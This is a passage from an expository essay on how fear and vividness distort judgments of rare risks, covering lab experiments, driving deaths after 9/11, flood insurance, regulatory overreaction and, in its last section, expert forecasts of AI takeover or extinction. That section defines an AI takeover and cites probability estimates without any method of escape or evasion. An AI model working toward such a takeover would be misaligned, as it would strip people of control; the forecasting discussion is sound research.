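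Welch therefore ran a second study in which he manipulated fear directly. Before deciding whether to volunteer to tell a joke, 32 students watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining*, and 30 did not. The film had nothing to do with telling jokes, so any fear it caused was incidental. Students who saw it rated their fear of telling the joke at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for the others. 6% of them agreed to tell one, compared with 33% of the others. By the day they were due to tell the jokes, the figures had fallen to zero and 13%.

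Fear from an unrelated film thus reduced volunteering, much as the approach of the joke-telling did. This makes it more plausible that fear caused the students in the first study to back out, but doesn't prove it, because the film and the passing of a week could have reduced volunteering in different ways.

Nearness can also affect people's estimates. Several studies have found that people become more pessimistic just before they receive important news about themselves, and Savitsky and colleagues (1998) linked this shift to physical arousal. A traveller at the departure gate may therefore be more afraid than she was when she booked, and also think a crash is more likely. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to ask for her estimate at both times, which Welch's experiments did not do.

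### Why it matters which emotion people feel

A vivid account of a disaster can make people angry as well as afraid, and the two emotions seem to have opposite effects on perceived risk. In a cover story from the Association for Psychological Science, Jennifer Lerner and Roxana Gonzalez suggest that anger makes people less sensitive to risk by giving them a sense of control and certainty. Lerner expected fear to do the reverse.

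Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) tested how emotions affect risk judgments in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. In late 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, they recruited a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They used writing tasks and news material to make some participants more afraid about the attacks and others angrier, then asked about future risks. The frightened participants gave higher risk estimates and planned more precautions than the angry ones. The same pattern appeared for fear and anger that people already felt.

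Men gave lower risk estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. This experiment has advantages over most of the others because its participants were not just students and the danger was real and recent.

The frightened participants changed their estimates, so the experiment supports the part of the theory in which feelings alter how people evaluate a risk. It doesn't test the part in which feelings override that evaluation, as in fear of flying.

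Later evidence on temperament is mixed. Lerner and Dacher Keltner had found that people who are fearful by nature are more pessimistic about risks and that angry people are more optimistic. A registered replication, with plans reviewed in advance, supported this for overall optimism. But it did not find the predicted pattern for negative events, which matter most here, or for willingness to take risks.

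### Rare events that people learn about from experience

In almost all the experiments so far, a researcher told people how likely something was or asked them to imagine it. But people learn about many everyday risks by taking them repeatedly and seeing what happens. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) showed that learning this way can lead people to underweight rare events instead of overweighting them.

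In one experiment, 100 students chose between gambles, with each student facing only some of the six problems. Half the students read a description of the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice that counted.

In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is an average loss of 3.2. Of those who read a description of the options, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who learned about them by pressing buttons to sample the outcomes.

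Small samples explain much of this result. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. The chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven tries is 0.9 to the power of 7, or 48%, so nearly half the people who sample that little will never see the large loss. The students also gave more weight to their most recent draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event.

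This difference, which researchers call the *description–experience gap*, limits any general claim that people overweight rare events. They tend to overweight those they read about and underweight those they know only from their own experience. Someone who has driven to work for twenty years without a serious accident is probably more reassured by that record than she should be.

Frequent flyers also have a record of safe flights to draw on, and many of them are relaxed. But a nervous flyer who takes one trip a year has little experience to weigh against what she reads about crashes. Hertwig and colleagues also used emotionally dull gambles, so their experiment does not show how much safe experience someone needs to outweigh one vivid story.

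### From laboratory risks to distant policy risks

These experiments differ from a real catastrophe in some ways that larger samples would not change. The threats are mild, and the delays run from minutes to a week, while people may expect a catastrophe in decades or not at all. The smallest probability in Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock experiment, 1%, is 800,000 times the risk of dying on a flight in the safer countries.

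Participants also usually respond alone, but public fear spreads between people. The psychiatrist Simon Wessely found a common pattern in case studies of mass panic. One person becomes frightened and shows symptoms such as hyperventilating, others see this and become anxious, and soon the whole room is affected. An experiment can show that an image or a countdown raises one person's fear, but not how much of a national reaction comes from the image and how much from other people's alarm.

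Some recent experiments deal with larger and more distant harms. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. The user fills in a form about their circumstances, and a language model uses the answers to write the opening of the story. The user then continues it for six or seven minutes and can accept or ignore phrases the model suggests.

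The researchers tested it in two experiments, registering their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. The first had 1,007 American participants, and one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment because of cuts to medical training grants. The second had 894 participants and concerned a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

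The table gives the effect of the personalised stories in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Psychological closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

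In both experiments, the stories raised psychological closeness by about 0.37 standard deviations more than the expert-written ones. Their effect on policy attitudes, however, was more than three times as large for satellites as for science funding. How much closer a risk feels is evidently not enough to predict how much people's policy attitudes will change.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people's views on science funding were already more settled than their views on satellite cybersecurity. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes to it. In the science experiment, the stories shifted the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject but hardly affected the rest.

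This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it directly. They also measured attitudes with two questions for science funding but seven for satellites. The choice of expert-written story probably matters less, because the gap between the two topics is just as clear in the comparison with unrelated writing.

The closeness result also calls for some caution. One of the two questions about science funding asked whether people could clearly imagine how cuts might affect them personally. Those using the system had just spent six minutes imagining such effects, while the comparison group had read about a girl whose cancer was cured, so a higher score after the writing task is not very surprising.

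Concrete detail also had drawbacks. The 14-month wait was among the features participants praised most often, but it was also among the most criticised because some found it unbelievable. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy.

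The researchers measured closeness and attitudes immediately after the task, so the effects may fade. Neither measure included an estimate of how likely the event was. People who felt closer to a satellite attack may have kept a sensible view of its probability, or they may have come to think it much more likely than the story justified. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel personal. In their example of how to set up a new scenario, gravity stops working.

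## What people and governments did after air disasters and other rare events

Most of the experiments so far measured what people said they would do or pay. After a real disaster, researchers can count journeys and deaths instead. The best-known attempt concerns the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which many Americans stopped flying.

### Driving after 11 September 2001

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) proposed in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that some of these people drove instead and that some died on the road as a result. Nobody records why a person is in a car, so he tested the idea with monthly national totals.

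Airline passenger-miles were 20%, 17% and 12% lower in October, November and December 2001 than in the same months of 2000. Driving rose, especially on rural interstates, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The table gives the growth in miles driven compared with the same months a year earlier.

| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1% |
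| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

Gigerenzer then compared fatal road crashes with the average for the same month in 1996–2000, a good baseline because the numbers had been very stable. Crashes in early 2001 were only about nine a month above that average, and he adjusted for this. Fatal crashes exceeded the baseline in each of the 12 months from October 2001, by 1,505 in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 people who died on the four hijacked planes.

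In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions. They attributed 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 deaths overall. Gigerenzer's figures for the same months work out at about 112 a month.

The two studies also differ on timing. Blalock and his co-authors found that the effect weakened over time, but the surplus Gigerenzer found was largest in January and March 2002, even though the drop in air travel had been shrinking since October. Both studies found evidence that road deaths rose, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

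The 0.5% growth in the last row of the table is relative to months that already included the extra driving, so it doesn't mean that traffic had returned to normal after a year, as Gigerenzer thought. If normal growth is 0.9% a year, a full return to normal would have appeared as a fall of about 1%. People were apparently still driving more than usual when fatal crashes went back to their old level, so the extra miles can't fully explain the extra deaths.

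*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* raises a more basic problem with Gigerenzer's first, three-month study. An ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals did from totals for their group. Flights fell and road deaths rose, but the totals don't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Deaths among drivers outside their home state seem to have risen more than deaths closer to home, as one would expect if long car journeys replaced flights, though not every analysis agrees.

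### Security queues, stress and good roads

Even people who switched from planes to cars may not have done so out of fear. New security measures made flying slower and less convenient, and Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon showed in 2007 that this could have put more people on the road. On a short route, an extra hour at the airport can make driving quicker than flying.

Su and colleagues (2009) proposed that stress after the September 11 attacks made people drive less well, which could have made the roads more dangerous even if no one had switched from flying to driving. Deaths per mile driven rose by 4.2% in the last three months of 2001, after falling in the same months of the two previous years. In the Northeast, the region closest to the attack on New York, they rose by 10.7%.

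Such a cause could explain much of the increase, according to Gigerenzer's own figures. About 3,000 fatal crashes normally happened each month, so the extra crashes he estimated amount to about 4% of a normal year's total. Driving grew by only about 2 percentage points more than usual. If each mile had been as dangerous as before, the extra driving would explain roughly half of the extra crashes.

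Evidence from Israel also supports the stress explanation. Stecklov and Goldstein found that traffic deaths rose three days after terrorist attacks. Goldstein suggests in Discover magazine that people stay home at first, then return to their routines before they have recovered. Previous research had linked high stress to aggressive driving.

Su and colleagues doubted that Americans had driven more than usual. But their test used only nine monthly figures, too few to detect even the fairly large effect in their data. Other analyses found an increase, which was largest in states with a lot of highway per inhabitant. Closeness to New York, a rough measure of fear, predicted the increase less well.

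Spain may have reacted differently because driving was a less readily available alternative there. In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that Spaniards, too, avoided the form of transport that terrorists had attacked, but road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer notes that train travel recovered within two months and that highway traffic fell. He suggests that this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism.

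### After the Washington collision of 2025

On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The collision was the deadliest US air disaster since 2001, but it was an accident and did not lead to new airport security queues.

The share of Americans who told YouGov they were afraid of flying rose from 13% in early January to 15% on the day after the collision and 17% on 19 February, two days after a Delta jet flipped over while landing in Toronto. Another 31% were slightly bothered by flying in the first two polls, and 34% in the last.

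People also became less convinced that flying was safe. In AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025), a poll of 1,112 adults on 6–10 February, a majority still thought it was. Sanders reported in *Poll says Americans are feeling more jittery about flying* (2025) that the share had fallen from 71% to 64% in a year. Each poll has a sampling error of about four points, so a seven-point fall is only slightly larger than chance could produce. The earlier poll was also taken soon after an accident, in which a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in mid-air.

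Republicans' views did not change, while the share of independents who thought flying was safe fell from about 60% to 40%. Everyone could see the same pictures of the crash, so vividness alone can't explain the difference. President Trump, a Republican, had assured Americans that flying was safe, and his supporters may have been more inclined to believe him.

Behaviour changed less than the opinions did. The fall reported in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *February 2025 U.S. Airline Traffic Data Down 4.6%* (2025) overstates any reaction to the collision, because February 2024 had an extra day. After seasonal adjustment, passenger numbers were 1.2% lower than a year earlier and only 0.2% lower than in January. They had already fallen 2.3% between December and January, according to the bureau's January release, and the collision came too late in the month to explain that drop.

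Many February passengers had bought their tickets before the collision, so later months are a better test. The bureau reported a rise of 1.0% from February in its March release and a fall of 2.2% from March in its April release. A delayed fear of flying probably doesn't explain the April fall, because it would have reduced travel in March too, and airlines were by then complaining about the economy.

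American Airlines, whose regional jet was in the collision, estimated that the resulting slowdown in bookings had cost it about $200 million, according to AviationPros' *American Airlines Loses $473M as Demand Falters* (2025). That is less than 2% of its revenue for the quarter, and its finance chief blamed the continuing weakness in March entirely on worry about the economy.

Delta seemed to avoid even that. On the day of the Toronto crash, 12.5% of consumers told YouGov they were most likely to buy their next ticket from Delta, and by 6 March the figure was 13.0%. However, YouGov averages these scores over eight weeks, which would hide much of a short drop.

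A year later, people still reported more caution than was visible in passenger numbers. In The Points Guy's *Fear of flying* (2026), a YouGov poll for the travel website, 13% said they were choosing other transport in light of recent incidents. Yet in the same month, February 2026, US airlines carried 1.5% more passengers than a year before, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Both can be true if the nervous people rarely flew anyway, but polls alone would exaggerate how many people a crash keeps from flying.

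### Flood insurance and fading precautions

The usual complaint about floods is that people do too little about them. Economists generally think that too few homeowners in the United States buy flood insurance. Standard homeowners' insurance does not cover flood damage, so owners have to decide each year whether to buy a separate policy at a price set by the federal government.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared government records of flood insurance policies with 18 years of major regional floods. After a flood, the share of homeowners with insurance in the affected communities rose by as much as 9%. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Sunstein attributes a similar rise and fall in earthquake insurance to availability.

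Gallagher reports that most buyers of flood insurance pay 30–40% more than their expected flood damage, to cover the cost of running the programme, although people often describe the insurance as subsidised. Owners of some older buildings pay roughly the expected damage. At these prices, an owner who can afford to repair a flooded basement might reasonably decline the insurance, while one who would lose most of her savings probably shouldn't.

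The later decline in demand is harder to defend. Gallagher assumes that each community's flood risk stayed the same, and the price hardly changed after a flood, so someone who thought the insurance worth buying the year after a flood had much the same reason to buy it five years later. But Gallagher could not follow individual policies, so part of the decline may come from people moving away. Demand did fall faster in growing communities, where newcomers had not seen the flood.

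Not everyone lets the insurance lapse. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied a storm that flooded homes both inside the official flood zone and just outside it. The rise in insurance vanished within three years inside the zone but lasted outside. People outside may have learned something new, namely that water could reach them at all. (They could also buy affordable policies, which makes it easier to keep paying.)

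### Why field data cannot isolate fear

Disasters tend to cause fear, new information and inconvenience at the same time. The September 2001 attacks frightened people, but they also showed that terrorists could turn several airliners into weapons on one morning, so travellers who then raised their estimate of the danger were not necessarily mistaken. Travellers also faced longer queues. National travel figures cannot show which of these factors kept people at home.

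Gallagher's study comes closer to separating them. Communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with the flooded area also bought more insurance, though the increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities. They had suffered no damage, so the news coverage probably prompted them to buy. Their response was just as large when the flooded community's history was unlike their own, which made its flood a poor guide to their own risk.

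This looks more like a response to vivid news than to useful information. But insurance records don't include people's feelings or probability estimates, so they can't isolate the effect of an immediate emotion.

### When governments overreact

Governments can make the same errors at greater expense. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, use "action bias" to mean taking excessive precautions. They think officials are prone to it because they want credit for acting, may be blamed for doing nothing, answer to frightened voters and share those voters' habits of mind.

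Zeckhauser and Sunstein use arsenic in drinking water as an example. Just before leaving office, the Clinton administration proposed cutting the permitted level from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The Bush administration suspended the change, then adopted it after a public outcry. Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked 67 Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic. When the question did not describe the cancer, students offered an average of $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. When it included a gruesome description, the averages were $250 and $212. Politicians who follow such opinion will spend almost as much on the smaller risk as on one ten times larger.

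The costs are clearest in Germany, which closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data on power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a social cost of €3–8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the policy worthwhile.

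Fukushima was only part of the reason for Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power. In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes traces the country's anti-nuclear movement to the 1970s and points out that some Germans remembered the fears after Chernobyl. In a 2015 survey, 81% of respondents still supported the phase-out. Deschenes thinks that nuclear accidents are more visible than deaths from pollution, which are hard to trace to a particular power plant.

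Alarm about buried chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York State, contributed to the creation of Superfund, a US programme for cleaning up such sites. Regulators set strict standards even where few people were at risk. Among 150 sites, most clean-ups could be expected to prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer each, at a cost of over $100 million per case.

Regulators' decisions seem to have reflected their own biases as well as public pressure. *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999) examined decisions at 130 sites and found signs of the availability heuristic in the regulators' choices. The regulators also failed to distinguish risks to people living near a site from risks to people who might live there in the future.

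Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that no single case proves an overreaction, because a precaution against a disaster that never came may still have been sensible. They rely on a pattern across dozens of cases, but they chose cases that illustrate overreaction, so the pattern can't show how often governments overreact or whether they more often do too little. In 1990, Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi had written that too little effort goes into reducing voluntary risks such as those from cars and diet.

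### In defence of public dread

Some responses may look like overreactions only because too few harms were counted. In *The Superfund Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a critic objects that the main health concern at mining sites is often damage to the nervous system from lead, which a calculation based on cancer cases would miss. The objection is a good one for those sites, but it doesn't apply where cancer is the main danger.

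People may also care about how a risk arises, not just how many it kills. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite a study in which the difference in outrage between nuclear waste and household radon affected people's responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. They mention, as an alternative to probability neglect, that people may want compensation for the outrage itself, however small the risk. If so, people are reacting partly to how others have treated them, and a lower probability would not fully address their concern.

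Lack of control is another common explanation for fear of flying, since a driver can brake but an airline passenger can do nothing. Gigerenzer sees some truth in it, but points out that the person next to the driver also has little control, yet usually feels little fear.

Trust probably explains more of the reaction to the Washington collision. In AP-NORC polls, confidence in federal agencies' ability to keep flying safe fell from 62% to 55%, while confidence in pilots and airlines did not change. That pattern does not look like indiscriminate panic. People may have reasonably suspected that the officials overseeing the system were doing a worse job. But the drop came from Democrats after a Republican took office, so party loyalty is at least as likely an explanation.

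Scholars also disagree about how much power over risk experts should have. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk, Sunstein wanted to give as much of that power as possible to expert agencies insulated from politics. In *Fear of Democracy*, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, John Gastil and Donald Braman objected that experts' cost-benefit analysis detaches the law from people's ideas of a good society. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) added that anyone committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss public perceptions as errors. Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that cultural differences in fear result largely from limited rationality, partly because people take their fears from those around them.

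Even Zeckhauser and Sunstein count reduced fear as a benefit. They compare some airport screening to mounted police, who may catch fewer criminals than squad cars but do more to calm the public. A government could therefore reasonably pay for some measures to reassure people, provided that they work and do not remind people of the threat.

These arguments give weaker support to Germany's nuclear policy. Coal smoke also harms people who never agreed to it and can't control it, so a dislike of imposed risks does not by itself favour coal. Nuclear power differs from coal because it could cause a single large disaster and because many Germans have distrusted it for decades. Voters may well accept more deaths from pollution to avoid the risk of such a disaster, but we can't tell from a survey showing support for the phase-out whether they knew about those deaths.

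## Whether AI catastrophe can be called overweighted

AI catastrophe, meaning an outcome such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, has never happened, so it has no accident record like flying's. Its absence so far is weak evidence of safety, because the systems that might cause it are new or do not exist yet.

Claiming that people overweight the risk of AI catastrophe therefore requires a substitute for the base rate. Expert forecasts are the obvious candidate, but they differ so much that almost any level of concern is consistent with at least one of them.

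### What experts have estimated

For several years the usual reference was *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers, so an estimate of 10% is above the median but below the mean.

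A newer survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), splits the risk by how fast AI improves. It reports an expert panel's views, from May and June 2026, on an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so using this panel as a benchmark requires first judging how fast AI is advancing.

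*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also give fairly low figures.

Some researchers are much more worried. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models on human feedback, recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and nobody can stop them (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, though a takeover would not necessarily mean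 extinction.

A week later, Christiano told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his three-year estimate is near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other recent estimates, including those of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

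| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
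| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a still wider range of estimates, from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers that 241 language models gave to the 2023 question. These answers are hardly independent evidence, because the models are trained on human writing, including writing about this risk.

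Some of the spread comes from different definitions, and news reports can hide this. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. A catastrophic outcome could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". Readers will picture the deaths, though some experts may have had a financial loss in mind.

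### An estimate of 5% under two benchmarks

Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% overestimates it fiftyfold if the true probability is 0.1%, and underestimates it fourfold if it is 20%.

Well-informed people hold views close to both of these benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The base rate for flying varies far less than the traveller's error, but whether someone overweights AI catastrophe at all depends on which expert's estimate is used as the benchmark.

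Her decision weight can also differ from her estimate. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to losses, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 11%, so she would act as though the danger were roughly twice as likely as she thinks. This makes her error worse if the true chance is 0.1%. If the true chance is 20%, it brings her closer, but she still underweights the danger even though she overweights her own estimate.

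By the higher estimates, AI catastrophe is not a rare event. Under the same curve, people underweight any probability above about 38%, so someone who accepts Irving's 50% would act as though it were 45%. If Irving is right, people who treat AI catastrophe as a remote possibility are giving it too little weight, which is the opposite of the frightened flyer's mistake.

### Films, scenarios and overweighting

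People who think the risk is overweighted can point out how easy an AI catastrophe is to picture. For decades, films have shown machines turning on their makers, and the availability heuristic can draw on fictional examples as well as real ones. Detailed forecasts of how AI might take over add dates and a plot. Each extra detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true as told, because more things have to happen.

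Many researchers suspect the public of this kind of error. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those who answered a question about other people's concerns said those concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that AI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies".

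The researchers' own answers contain a similar anomaly. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of 661 researchers how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. This is one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it should be no more likely than AI advances causing it in any way. Yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, and the mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%.

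With samples of this size, the gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance, and the smaller 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Similarly, people offered more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause. Naming a cause may make an outcome easier to picture and so make it seem more likely, even to experts. But the effect is small compared with how much the experts disagree.

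A talk can also move people's estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. The survey's broad answer ranges exaggerate the change in the median, and the mean rose only from about 51% to 57%. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

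Newcomers may have responded to a frightening picture, but they also heard arguments for the first time, and heard Kestin put counterarguments to Soares. A person who hears a good new argument ought to change her mind. No comparison group heard the same case in drier language, so it is unclear how much of the response was to the picture and how much to the arguments.

Severin Field came closer to separating vividness from argument by giving experts one of four passages at random. One was a scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose for being vivid and emotionally resonant, and another was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. The scenario changed the experts' views no more than the article did. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, which is probably too few to detect an effect as small as the average one Blondé and Girandola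 found.

Films could even make people less worried. Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as *The Terminator*, may help explain why some AI experts dismiss it. Even if films do raise people's estimates of the risk, those estimates could still be reasonable or too low, although a film is a bad reason to raise them.

### Too little fear of what has never happened

The availability heuristic also supports the opposite view, that people underweight AI catastrophe. Nobody can remember one, so people may find it hard to take the possibility seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, has made this argument about global risks in general. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of unprecedented disasters the "tragedy of the uncommons".

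Weber makes a fuller version of the argument, about climate change, in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. She holds that rare events usually cause less concern than they deserve, but too much when they do occur. Her explanation draws on the difference between learning about a risk from a description and learning about it from experience. For example, parents who read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccination may refuse it, while their doctor, who remembers thousands of uneventful injections, recommends it.

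When Weber wrote, most people's experience of the climate resembled the doctor's experience of vaccines, because few had suffered serious consequences. Using a chatbot every day without coming to harm is similarly reassuring. Weber adds that people think about distant events in abstract terms, which arouse little feeling.

Her argument is harder to apply to AI. Climate scientists had measurements and models and largely agreed that the risks were serious, so she could say that the public was too calm about the climate. AI researchers have no comparable agreement, so the public is not necessarily too calm about AI. People also know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, and Hertwig and colleagues found that people tend to overweight rare events they read about.

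Forecasts of smaller AI disasters give better evidence of underweighting. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public's estimate was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI itself. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade ahead of predictions. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while AI experts had given 24.6%. (A comparison limited to advances that happened favours anyone who gave high numbers to everything.)

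The 2026 panel's median expert thinks fast AI progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by five, so anyone who agrees and has been surprised by how fast AI has advanced should raise their estimate of that risk. Christiano appears to have reasoned this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

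### Numbers that may be too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the benchmark itself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody has a sound method for producing these numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to base an estimate on. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. The unknowns with AI concern technology and governance, and there is no comparable theory of either.

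Probability estimates for AI catastrophe rest only on the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". If they are right, comparing the public's fear with expert forecasts may just be comparing two sets of feelings.

Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

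A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare catastrophes are accurate, because someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an accurate forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a cautious one who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. Showing from their scores that the accurate forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

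This argument is strongest if the true risk is tiny. The larger short-term estimates can be tested over time, though slowly. The chance of a year without a takeover is 90% if the annual risk is 10%, and 99.9% if it is 0.1%. One such year should therefore lower the odds of the higher figure relative to the lower one by only about a tenth. Christiano also gave Patel a forecast that will be easier to check: "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

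Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities in public policy, not to forecasting as research. Narayanan also co-wrote the 2025 paper on the expert panel. But governments still have to set policy in the meantime, and a government that ignores the risk because nobody can estimate it is acting as though the probability were low. If the numbers are too poor to use, nobody can use them to show that the public's fear is excessive either.

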